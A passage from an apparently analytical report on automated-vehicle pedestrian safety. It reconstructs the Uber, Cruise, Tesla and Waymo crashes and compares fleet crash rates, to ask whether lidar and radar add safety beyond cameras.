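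At 9:58 p.m. on March 18, 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by street lamps. Herzberg was wearing a dark coat, her bicycle had no side reflectors, and the nearest crosswalk was over 100 m away. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with a roof lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary.

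The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data. The table uses the NTSB timeline, with approximate distances calculated from the car's speed.

| Time before impact | Distance | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | Vehicle (radar) | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 s | 100 m | Unknown object (lidar) | Stationary |
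| 4.2 s | 80 m | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8–2.7 s | 72–52 m | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | Bicycle | In the car's path |

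Radar detected Herzberg when the car was about 110 m away. A car traveling at 44 mph that starts braking after 0.5 s stops in about 38 m, so there was ample time to stop.

The software made poor use of the time after it first detected the pedestrian, because it discarded the record of her earlier positions each time it changed her label. It treated unknown objects as stationary and assumed that vehicles and bicycles in a traffic lane would follow the lane. It never labeled her a pedestrian, which the NTSB attributes to a design that made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk. At an ordinary walking pace, she would have moved about 6 m sideways between the first detection and the last row of the table. Software that kept her positions when the label changed could have measured that movement without classifying her correctly.

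When the software finally placed Herzberg in the car's path, it waited one second instead of braking. Uber had programmed this pause before any emergency maneuver because it was worried about false alarms. During the pause, the software could check the hazard or the operator could take over. The car would then brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gently. The car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked at 7 m/s² from 1.2 s before impact, with 0.2 s for the brakes to act, it would have reached her at about 24 mph. It would also have reached her slightly later, which might have given her time to walk clear.

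The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* lists the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been streaming a television show on her phone and looked up about a second before impact. The NTSB also faulted Uber for poorly managing the known limits of its software and for rarely checking on its operators.

Another sensor would probably have made no difference, since the software had already been detecting Herzberg for over five seconds. A thermal camera might only have added another label for her. Different software using the same sensors might well have been enough to avoid the crash. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The revised software kept an object's history when its label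 changed.

The Volvo's own automatic emergency braking, a simpler system that used a camera and radar, might also have done better, but it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies thought that the radars might interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to rank commands from two systems. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement with its own system on. The system would have braked 1.4 s before impact, and the car would have missed her in 17 of the 20 because slowing down gave her time to walk out of the way. In the other three, it would have hit her at less than 10 mph. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the system would have performed.

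The case does provide some evidence for lidar and radar. In the recordings from the car's forward cameras, Herzberg becomes visible only about 2 s before impact, when the car was 38 m away, which is just enough distance to stop if the brakes take hold within 0.5 s. Radar had detected her from nearly three times as far. However, investigators who visited the site at the same hour found that visibility was considerably better than in the video, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down. A better camera might therefore have recorded her much earlier.

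### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

On October 2, 2023, at 9:29 p.m., a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco hit a woman whom another car had just knocked into its lane. The Cruise car then dragged her about 6 m. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the engineering firm Exponent did a technical analysis. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' accounts into one timeline.

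The Cruise car and a Nissan had stopped side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, the woman entered the crosswalk on the far side of the junction against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, 2.9 s before the Cruise car did.

The Cruise car had been tracking the pedestrian for more than half a minute when the Nissan hit her. Its software had predicted paths for her and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it did not check whether two other road users might collide. One of the car's cameras recorded the impact. About a second later, the software stopped tracking her continuously, and from then on it labeled her a pedestrian only intermittently.

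The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane about 6.6 m ahead of the car, 0.78 s before the second impact. Exponent found that if the car had braked at that moment, it would have avoided hitting her. A car at 18.4 mph needs 4.8 m to stop at 7 m/s², so the brakes would have had to take hold within about 0.2 s. The Cruise car commanded braking about half a second after she entered the lane, in response to an unidentified object in front of it, and hit her at 18.6 mph.

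A quick response to the first collision would have left much more room. When the Nissan hit the pedestrian, the Cruise car was traveling at 17.6 mph and was about 23 m from the point where it would hit her. If its brakes had taken hold 0.5 s after the first collision, it would have stopped roughly 15 m short of that point. Exponent's report, as summarized in Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, held that the car could not have predicted the accident, which may be true of the Nissan hitting her. But the car had recorded that collision, and many drivers would brake on seeing someone hit in the next lane.

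The second error was worse because the car drove off again after stopping with the woman underneath it. Its collision software had classified the crash as a side impact, and it was programmed to pull over after side impacts. It started moving about a twentieth of a second after it stopped and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped again only because a wheel was slipping against her legs, which the software registered as a fault in the car's motion. Otherwise, it might have dragged her up to 30 m.

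Lidar helped little at this stage because the car's body hid most of the pedestrian from the sensors once she was close. A camera on the left side recorded her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected her legs but did not label or track them. Exponent found no hardware or software fault, meaning that the system worked as designed but was not designed to handle this situation.

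A sensor aimed under the car might have prevented the dragging, and so might a bumper pressure sensor that located the impact correctly. But sensors and fast reactions, as Koopman puts it, "only present the possibility of safety". The car already had enough information to follow a much simpler rule: if a car has hit something and has just lost track of a nearby pedestrian, it should stay where it is until a person has looked at the video. Cruise's remote staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already moving by then.

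Both crashes are therefore evidence that adding sensors is not enough to protect pedestrians. They are only weak evidence against the claim that more sensors help, because in each case at least one sensor had registered the pedestrian and the software failed to use that data. Nothing suggests that either woman would have been safer if the car had used the same software with only cameras.

### Tesla: a death in low sun

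The Tesla case differs because the cameras themselves may have recorded too little. On November 28, 2023, Johna Story, 71, got out of her car on an Arizona highway to help direct traffic around vehicles that had crashed in blinding sun glare. A Tesla Model Y running Full Self-Driving (FSD) hit her at high speed and killed her. TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* describes this as the first known pedestrian death linked to Tesla's automation. According to CBS News, the crash happened in Rimrock and the car was a 2021 model. The car may have been built with radar, but by the time of the crash FSD relied on cameras alone.

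According to Futurism, the footage shows the Tesla driving toward a setting sun and veering left as a man waves at it. If the car veered in response to the man, either the cameras or the driver had detected him. Investigators have not published what the detector recorded of Story, so the cause could be saturated pixels that hid her or software that ignored her although she was visible.

It is also uncertain whether another sensor would have saved her. An older car radar might have picked up her weak echo too late for a car at highway speed to stop, or its software might have discarded the echo as coming from a stationary object. Lidar would have had a better chance because it can detect people from farther away, although a low sun behind her would have added noise in that direction. The stopped vehicles around her would have been easier for either sensor to detect, and slowing down for them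 might have saved her.

Human eyesight was no better in these conditions. Story was on the road because glare had already caused human drivers to crash. A camera-only car that saw as well as those drivers would also have been unsafe there unless it slowed down.

### How the federal investigation grew

Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on June 27, 2024, seven months after it happened. On October 17, 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million cars. By then, it had identified four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One was the crash that killed Story, and another injured someone.

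On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last step before it closes an investigation or seeks a recall. The number of crashes had risen to nine, still with one death and one injury, and the agency had raised its estimate of the cars affected to 3,203,754. It also listed six more recent incidents to examine. There may be other crashes, because Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labeling kept it from identifying them consistently.

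Story is the only pedestrian mentioned in NHTSA's accounts of the nine crashes. In the additional crashes identified through Tesla's answers, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. These crashes are a better argument for radar than Story's death is, because a car returns a much stronger radar echo than a person. For the same reason, the eight other crashes provide little evidence about whether radar would help a car avoid people.

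### Degradation detection and late alerts

NHTSA is investigating an alleged defect in FSD's degradation detection, the software that checks whether the cameras' view is still good enough for driving and warns the driver if it isn't. Tesla introduced this software when it began to drop radar in mid-2021, but the lack of radar is not the alleged defect.

In the crashes it reviewed, the agency found that the system either failed to recognize common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact. At 65 mph, a driver who takes 1.5 s to apply the brakes needs 104 m to stop. The car covers that distance in 3.6 s at that speed, so a later alert can't prevent a collision with a stationary object by braking alone. An earlier alert helps only if the driver can see the object despite the conditions that impaired the cameras.

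Degradation detection has its own misses and false alarms. If it triggers at every flash of sun between trees, drivers will stop paying attention to it, and if Tesla raises the threshold, it will fail to warn them in some conditions that matter. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated July 2, NHTSA asked for the thresholds and the counts of correct and false warnings, and asked why a 2024 update had changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. An alert without a chime might annoy drivers less, but someone who isn't looking at the screen could miss it.

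The day after Tesla reported Story's death, it began developing an update to degradation detection. According to Tesla's analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. An earlier warning counts as an effect even if the driver still fails to brake, so the update would not necessarily have prevented those three crashes. Tesla identified no effect on the other six. NHTSA has concerns about both the original system and the updated one.

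Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal 'Full Self-Driving' pedestrian crash* quotes Tesla executives on an April 2026 earnings call. They said that the company had changed the cameras some months earlier and that recent software makes FSD unavailable if a camera's view isn't clear, for example because of built-up residue. This should help with a dirty camera, which the car can detect before it sets off, but glare can appear in a second as the road turns west, when the car is already moving fast. Tesla has also settled a lawsuit by Story's daughter on undisclosed terms.

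The investigation leaves out darkness, the condition in which most pedestrians die. The letter defines reduced visibility as something the car cannot clear, and notes that headlights may clear darkness and wipers ordinary rain. A finding for or against Tesla will therefore be little evidence of how well its cameras detect people at night. It will also concern a system that warns a human driver, and a Cybercab has no human driver.

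### Photon counting and "Radar Saves Us"

Tesla has said it solved the glare problem in software. On an April 2025 earnings call, it described a "direct photon-counting" capability that, according to NHTSA's summary, eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

The phrase appears to mean that the neural network uses the sensor's raw brightness readings instead of a processed picture. Cameras usually compress those readings to produce an image that looks good on a screen. For example, a sensor may record 4,096 levels of brightness while the image has only 256, so 16 neighboring levels can merge into one. If a pedestrian differs from a bright background by 10 levels, that difference may be lost in the picture but remain in the raw data.

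This could be an improvement, as better image processing was in imec's tests. But it can't eliminate the effect of glare, because the raw data contains the same saturated pixels and noise from scattered light. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, a list of the cars and software versions that have the feature, and an assessment of whether it would have improved detection in each crash. It also asked whether Tesla changed the thresholds for degradation warnings because of the feature. If the feature works less well than Tesla believes, fewer warnings would make the cars more dangerous.

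In the same letter, NHTSA asked about a Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which the company had submitted earlier in the investigation. The agency wrote that the document "appears particularly relevant" to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. It demanded the internal messages about the document, the technical reports and test records behind it, and an explanation of how it relates to changes in degradation detection.

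The document is not public. Electrek infers from the title that it almost certainly analyzes situations that radar detects and cameras miss. That is plausible, but the title could equally refer to a few examples that an engineer collected, or to an argument that Tesla later tested and rejected. In the messages Electrek published, Musk held that "the probability of safety will be higher with pure vision" than with vision and the radar then available.

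Tesla removed radar from a fleet that otherwise stayed much the same, so its test records may include a comparison that no track test has made, between similar cars with and without a second kind of sensor. NHTSA asked Tesla for any validation in poor visibility from before and after the change, and for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

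Tesla's answers were due on August 12. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to September 23 for several of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and the individual crashes. By early December 2026, there was no public sign of Tesla's answers, a recall or a decision to close the case.

### When a hidden pedestrian comes into view

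Lidar, radar and better cameras may not help if a pedestrian steps out from behind a vehicle, because the vehicle blocks the sensors' line of sight until then.

Picture the street from above. A car is passing a row of stopped vehicles, and its sensor is a sideways distance s from the line formed by their near sides. The sensor is a distance D short of the rear corner of an SUV. Just beyond that corner, at a distance g, a child is about to run out through the gap between the SUV and the next vehicle. A straight line from the sensor past the corner slants into the gap. Where it reaches the child's position, it is a distance

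p = g·s/D

behind the line of the vehicles' sides. The sensor has a clear view of her only once she is closer to the road than that. If s is 2 m, g is 0.5 m and D is 20 m, p is just 5 cm. At 7 m it is 14 cm. In practice, she comes into view as she steps past the side of the SUV.

From there, she needs a time T = c/u to reach the car's path, where c is the sideways gap between the car and the stopped vehicles and u is her speed. In the worst case, the car would arrive at the same moment, so it is v·T away when she appears. It can stop in that distance only if v·T is at least v·t + v²/(2a), where t is again the delay before the brakes take hold and a the deceleration. Rearranged, this gives the highest speed at which the car can always stop:

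v = 2a(T − t)

The table uses a deceleration of 7 m/s², a walking speed of 1.4 m/s and a running speed of 3 m/s.

| Sideways gap | Walking, 0.2 s delay | Walking, 0.5 s delay | Running, 0.2 s delay | Running, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 16 mph | 7 mph | 4 mph | No safe speed |
| 2 m | 38 mph | 29 mph | 15 mph | 5 mph |
| 3 m | 61 mph | 51 mph | 25 mph | 16 mph |

A car can safely pass parked vehicles at a higher speed if its computer is faster or it leaves more space. With a 0.2 s delay, an extra metre of space raises the safe speed from 4 to 15 mph where a child might run out. Driving past every row of parked vehicles at 4 mph is impractical, so designers have to judge when a child is likely to appear, such as near a school at drop-off time.

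### Waymo in Santa Monica, 2026

On January 23, 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., a driverless Waymo hit a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. It was daylight, and the road was dry. According to preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the fifth and ran across the road between it and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo was traveling at 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone, about 12 m past the end of a 15 mph zone. It braked but hit her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

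Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) states that the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

These speeds allow a rough reconstruction. Braking at 7 m/s², the car would travel 3.6 m while slowing from 17 to 6 mph. If the brakes began to slow the car 0.2 s after she appeared, she came into view about 5.1 m ahead of the bumper and 0.9 s before impact. A child running at 3 m/s covers 2.7 m in that time, which would take her across most of the car's width if the car was about a metre from the queue. That fits with an impact near the far headlight. The next table shows the impact speed for other initial speeds or later braking, assuming she appeared at the same distance.

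| Speed when she appeared | Impact speed, 0.2 s delay | Impact speed, 0.5 s delay |
|---|---|---|
| 10 mph | Stops in time | Stops in time |
| 15 mph | Stops 0.5 m short | 10 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 20 mph | 13 mph | 19 mph |
| 25 mph | 21 mph | 25 mph |

The 0.5 s delay reproduces Waymo's figure for a human driver, so the car's claimed advantage is braking about 0.3 s sooner. That seems plausible for a computer, and at this distance it makes a large difference. A small difference in speed matters just as much. The car would have just stopped in time at 16 mph, or at 17 mph if the brakes had taken hold 0.07 s sooner. At the 15 mph limit that had applied 12 m earlier, it would have stopped with half a metre to spare. The exact margins depend on the assumed braking, and neither Waymo nor the NTSB has published the car's full data.

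Another type of sensor would probably not have helped. The car already had cameras, lidar and radar, and all three faced the same obstruction. The light was good, so a car with only cameras could have detected the pedestrian at about the same moment. Waymo's lidar once detected another pedestrian's feet under a bus, but the company doesn't report a similar early detection in this crash.

Waymo's comparison sets a demanding standard because its reference driver always has their eyes on the hazard, which Kusano (2023), in *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data*, describes as "not an achievable state for real human drivers". A real driver might have been checking a mirror and hit the girl at the full 17 mph. But the comparison is also generous to Waymo, because the model starts from the Waymo's own speed and position. It leaves out whether a careful person, seeing children and a queue outside a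 school, would have been driving more slowly.

NHTSA opened an investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), into whether the car had used appropriate caution, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The investigation covers an estimated 3,067 Waymo cars. The NTSB had not determined a probable cause when it released its preliminary findings in March. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* also considers it unclear whether the car should have been more cautious. On the arithmetic above, slightly more caution would have prevented the collision, so Waymo's fast reaction doesn't show that the car was cautious enough.

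### What case reports cannot show

Investigators don't report on collisions that a car avoided, so their reports can't show how often a sensor prevents one. If lidar had prevented 50 collisions for each one that still happened, the only report would be about a car with lidar that hit someone. Likewise, the death in Arizona shows that a camera-only system can fail in glare, but not how often such systems drive through glare without hitting anyone.

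Crashes are unevenly documented. NHTSA told Tesla in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) that it had found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three further deaths from federal records so heavily redacted that it is hard to learn much from them. By contrast, the public record of Herzberg's death covers the crash second by second, partly because Uber gave investigators a full set of data.

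The estimates of what would have happened otherwise are even weaker, since they come mostly from companies with an interest in the answer. Uber assessed its own revised software, Volvo its own brakes, Tesla its own update and Waymo its own reaction time. The estimates may all be right, but outsiders can't rerun the analyses without the data. Even a perfect reconstruction of one crash wouldn't show how many similar encounters ended safely, which is why fleet-wide crash rates divide crashes by miles driven.

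## Crash rates of deployed fleets

Waymo publishes enough data to calculate a pedestrian crash rate. Tesla publishes collision rates for its supervised cars, but they contain little information about crashes with pedestrians.

### Waymo's record and the human benchmark

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. On its safety data page, Waymo reports 7 crashes that injured a pedestrian over that distance and estimates that human drivers would have had 93. That is 93% fewer, or one crash per 39 million miles instead of one per 2.9 million.

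The seven include every crash with an alleged pedestrian injury, no matter how minor the injury or who was at fault. The Santa Monica collision should be one of them, since the girl reported minor injuries.

To estimate the crash rate of human drivers, Waymo starts with police-reported crashes and total miles driven in the counties where it operates, counting only passenger vehicles and leaving out freeways. It then gives more weight to the areas where its own cars drive most. Suppose human drivers injure a pedestrian once per million miles downtown and once per 10 million miles in the suburbs. If they do 20% of their driving downtown, their overall rate is 0.28 injuries per million miles. A robotaxi fleet with 60% of its miles downtown should be compared with a human rate of 0.64.

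Finally, Waymo corrects for crashes that nobody reported to the police. NHTSA puts these at 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo counts every 68 reported crashes as 100. Without this correction, the expected number would fall from 93 to about 63, and Waymo's reduction would fall from 93% to 89%. The 32% is a national average for all injury crashes, so it may be wrong for pedestrian crashes in these cities.

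The benchmark does not adjust for time of day, because the mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison understates the advantage of Waymo's cars if they do more late-night driving than other cars on the same streets, and overstates it if they do less. Waymo's summary also doesn't separate the seven crashes into day and night, so it can't show whether the reduction holds in the dark.

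*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied much the same method to the first 56.7 million miles, through January 2025. This peer-reviewed study found significantly fewer pedestrian injury crashes than the benchmark, and no significant increase in any of the 11 crash types. At the current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had only about 19 pedestrian injury crashes over that distance, so the newer data gives a much better estimate of the reduction.

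Waymo supplies the mileage, and its researchers developed the method. Quartz notes that critics want more independent evaluations. However, the crash counts come from federally required reports, and anyone can download the data and repeat the calculation.

### How certain the reduction is

Seven crashes is a small count, so chance alone could have made it somewhat higher or lower. Counts of rare, separate events roughly follow a Poisson distribution, which gives a 95% interval of 2.8 to 14.4 for a count of 7. If the fleet's long-run average over this distance were 14.4 crashes, it would have 7 or fewer only 2.5% of the time, and 7 or more would be just as rare if the average were 2.8.

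The next table shows the reduction if the benchmark is right and if it is too high.

| Benchmark | Crashes expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Without the correction for unreported crashes | 63 | 89% | 77–96% |
| Half of Waymo's | 46.5 | 85% | 69–94% |

Waymo's cars almost certainly injure far fewer pedestrians per mile than human drivers do on the same streets. The human benchmark would have to be more than six times too high for the data to be consistent with no reduction.

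It is much less clear how much of Waymo's lower crash rate comes from its sensors. The human drivers in the benchmark include people who were drunk, speeding or looking at a phone. Waymo's cars avoid these causes of crashes, but a robotaxi with only cameras would too. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be more informative, but Waymo points out that nobody has good data on how many miles such drivers cover.

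Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, which followed earlier work led by the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars overall and 90% fewer than human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Newer cars' safety features, such as automatic emergency braking, therefore probably explain little of the difference.

### Whether the record covers deaths

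In 2024, 7,080 pedestrians died on US roads, and Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year. That is 2.2 deaths per billion miles. At that rate, human drivers would have killed 0.6 pedestrians over the distance Waymo's cars have driven. The human rate on Waymo's streets may be higher, because city streets have more pedestrians than the average US road. If it were three times the national rate, the expected number of deaths would be about 1.8.

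Human drivers would have a 55% chance of killing no pedestrians over that distance if the expected number of deaths is 0.6, and a 17% chance if it is 1.8. Even zero deaths would therefore not show that Waymo's cars kill fewer pedestrians than people do. Zero deaths would be convincing at the usual 95% level only if the benchmark predicted about 3, which would take 1.4 billion miles at the national rate or 450 million at three times that rate. At 4 million miles a week, Waymo would reach 450 million within a year of June 2026 but would need about five years to reach 1.4 billion.

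Waymo also considers its mileage too low to test for a difference in deaths, and it doesn't report them separately. The nearest category is crashes that killed or seriously injured anyone. Waymo's figures imply about 3 of these, compared with 58 expected, a 95% reduction (interval about 85–99%). This is encouraging, but it isn't specific to pedestrians, since the category includes people in cars.

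The reduction in injuries may not carry over to deaths, many of which happen on dark or fast roads. Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

Simulations can supplement mileage data. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with its system in simulation. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The first result may be due more to obeying traffic rules than to better sensing, and both results depend on how realistic Waymo's simulation is.

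### Tesla's supervised fleet

Tesla reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles with supervised FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver, according to Electrek. If the two figures were comparable, FSD with a supervising driver would be eight times safer.

In a U.S. Senate (2026) letter to NHTSA, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal object that Tesla counts its own crashes only when an airbag deploys, but compares them with federal data on crashes in which a vehicle was towed away, many of which are less severe. Tesla argues that tow-away crashes are the closest match in severity among the federal sources it considered. The senators reply that federal data has a separate category for airbag deployments.

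They also object that Tesla compares its cars with a US fleet that is much older on average and has fewer safety features. Researchers whom Reuters interviewed made both criticisms too, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla’s ‘Full Self-Driving’ Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA said in June that it was reviewing the letter.

Other objections concern crashes that Tesla may not count. A severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, and Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before impact, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. The shorter window probably matters less for pedestrian crashes than for others, because someone who steps out from behind a van is usually in danger for less than five seconds.

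Comparing FSD with human-driven Teslas avoids the mismatch between airbag and tow-away crashes and much of the difference in age. The following rates cover North America from January to October 2025 and come from *Article 39*, a dashboard Tesla prepared for European regulators. The human-driven cars have active safety features such as automatic emergency braking.

| Road type | Major collisions per million miles, human driver | Major collisions per million miles, supervised FSD | Reduction | Share of human-driven miles | Share of FSD miles |
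|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.213 | 0.118 | 45% | 46% | 63% |
| Arterial | 0.459 | 0.144 | 69% | 10% | 11% |
| Urban collector | 0.760 | 0.383 | 50% | 33% | 22% |
| Local access | 0.999 | 0.597 | 40% | 11% | 4% |

Across all roads, Teslas using FSD have 61% fewer major collisions per mile than human-driven Teslas. But drivers use FSD more on highways, which have the fewest collisions per mile. If the human-driven Teslas had covered the same mix of roads, FSD would have 49% fewer major collisions per mile, or about half as many, whereas Tesla's headline figures show an eightfold difference.

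Even that smaller difference may not come from FSD itself. Tesla acknowledges that the comparison doesn't control for light, weather, traffic or the difficulty of the scene. If drivers take over in fog or glare, the hardest miles count as human driving. The driver also prevents some crashes that FSD would have caused. Suppose the software alone would hit a pedestrian once per million miles and drivers prevented 95% of those collisions. The recorded rate would be one collision per 20 million miles, but a Cybercab, which has no driver to intervene, would hit pedestrians 20 times as often with the same software.

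A more basic problem is that a fatal collision with a pedestrian could be missing from both of Tesla's categories. Tesla records a collision only if an airbag or similar restraint deploys, or if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 0.15 seconds. Hitting a pedestrian doesn't usually set off the airbags. When a 2,000 kg car hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 40 mph, the impact slows the car by only about 2.3 km/h, and braking hard at the same time would add 3.8 km/h, for a total of about 6 km/h. Tesla acknowledges in its methodology that federal data on deaths includes some "difficult-to-detect incidents involving certain object types", though it doesn't name pedestrians.

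The dashboard divides collisions by severity and road type, not by whether the car hit a pedestrian, so it gives no pedestrian crash rate. The closest measure comes from test drives in six European cities, where safety drivers had to intervene at 161 of 47,474 crosswalks, or about one in 295. The rate was 0.32% in the daytime runs and 0.38% in the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In rain it was 0.21%. These figures give no sign that the cameras did much worse in rain or poor light, but they are weak evidence about detection because Tesla doesn't state how many of the crosswalks had anyone on them, and an intervention could have had a cause other than a missed pedestrian.

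### Tesla's driverless cars

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in roughly 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one per 57,000 miles, according to *Elon Musk’s biggest bet hits a pothole* (Grzelewski, 2026). The article puts this at nearly four times the human rate. The comparison is rough, partly because robotaxi companies have to report minor contacts that human drivers often don't. A safety monitor was also in the car for many of those miles, so the crash rate doesn't measure the cameras and software alone.

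One of the crashes involved a cyclist, according to Electrek's *Tesla’s own Robotaxi data confirms crash rate 3x worse than humans*. At the average benchmark rate for Waymo's cities, human drivers would have about 0.3 pedestrian injury crashes in 800,000 miles. They would therefore most likely have none over that distance, and a fleet that also had none could still have a underlying rate about ten times theirs.

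The Cybercab has an even shorter record. Tesla began commercial service in Austin with a small number of the cars on September 3, 2026, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Loynds (2026) reports in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that the model had been in eight crashes by mid-November. Four involved cars without a driver, and the other four involved supervised cars with steering wheels and pedals. Loynds describes Cybercabs hitting other vehicles, hitting a pothole and driving over a kerb, but none hitting a pedestrian.

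Those eight crashes can't be converted into a rate without the number of miles driven, which NHTSA doesn't require companies to report. With no pedestrian injury crashes, a driverless Tesla fleet would need about 9 million miles to show that its rate was below the human benchmark, and about 116 million to show that it was no worse than Waymo's. Any pedestrian injury would raise both figures.

### Why Waymo against Tesla is not a test of lidar

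Even with enough miles, a difference between the two companies' crash rates would not measure the effect of lidar, because the companies also differ in other ways. The table lists some of them.

| | Waymo | Tesla, supervised FSD | Tesla robotaxis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensors for detecting road users | Cameras, lidar and radar | Cameras | Cameras |
| Human role | Remote staff give the car information | Driver supervises | Safety monitors in some cars; remote staff sometimes drive |
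| Roads | Mapped city streets | 63% of miles on highways | Initially Austin |
| Main crash measure | Any alleged injury | Airbag deployment or sudden change in speed | Crashes reported to NHTSA |
| Miles in the data above | 271.3 million | 1.9 billion | 0.8 million |

Lighting alone could create a large difference between fleets' pedestrian death rates. As noted earlier, the risk of a fatal pedestrian injury on lit streets is about 2.9 times as high after dark. If two fleets had identical sensors and software, but one did half its driving after dark and the other a fifth, the first would have about 41% more pedestrian deaths per mile. Tesla's Austin service once stopped at 11 p.m., according to Loynds, though it now runs around the clock. Differences in speed would have a similar effect.

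Detailed maps could help Waymo's cars anticipate pedestrians by showing where the crosswalks are before any sensor detects them. The companies' software also differs. According to Fortune (2026), NHTSA is investigating dozens of incidents in which Teslas with partial self-driving software ran red lights or broke other traffic rules. A car that runs a red light may hit someone in the crosswalk, but lidar can't detect the color of a traffic light.

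Remote staff can also cause crashes. A remote operator drove a Tesla robotaxi into a tree stump in Houston in May, the third such crash the company has reported, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). These crashes count against Tesla's fleet but are poor evidence of how well its automated detection works. For a long time, outsiders couldn't tell them apart from other crashes because Tesla asked NHTSA to redact parts of its crash reports, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.

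If driverless Teslas matched Waymo's pedestrian crash rate over a few hundred million miles, on similar streets and at similar times, that would show that cameras are enough for that level of safety. A worse rate would not show that cameras are inadequate, because other differences between the fleets might be the cause.

### Comparisons that would isolate the sensor

A better test would change only the sensors. For example, a company with lidar on its cars could train one system on all the sensor data from a set of recorded drives and another on only the camera data from the same drives, with a similar amount of computing. It would then replay new recorded drives through both systems and note when each first detected every pedestrian. Switching off lidar in a finished system would be unfair to cameras, because the network would have learned to rely on lidar data.

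Testing a camera-only system and a full system with lidar and radar on the same recordings takes far fewer miles than counting crashes, because both face the same pedestrians. Suppose the recordings contain 10,000 people who come near the car's path. The camera-only system detects 35 of them too late while the full system detects them in time, and the reverse happens with 5. If the systems were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about once in 700,000 trials. The two systems would need the same false-alarm rate, and people would have to check that the labels included pedestrians whom only the camera recorded.

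Replaying a recording can show whether a system would have braked, but not everything that would have happened next. Once the simulated car slows down earlier than the real one did, the recording no longer matches its position, and the pedestrian might have reacted differently. A simulator can model what happens after that point, but this requires more assumptions.

Waymo's experiment with sensors removed during training comes close to this design, but Axios reported it without figures. The STELLAR test described earlier has published figures, but only for adding cameras to lidar. Neither measured how many pedestrian collisions the extra sensor would prevent.

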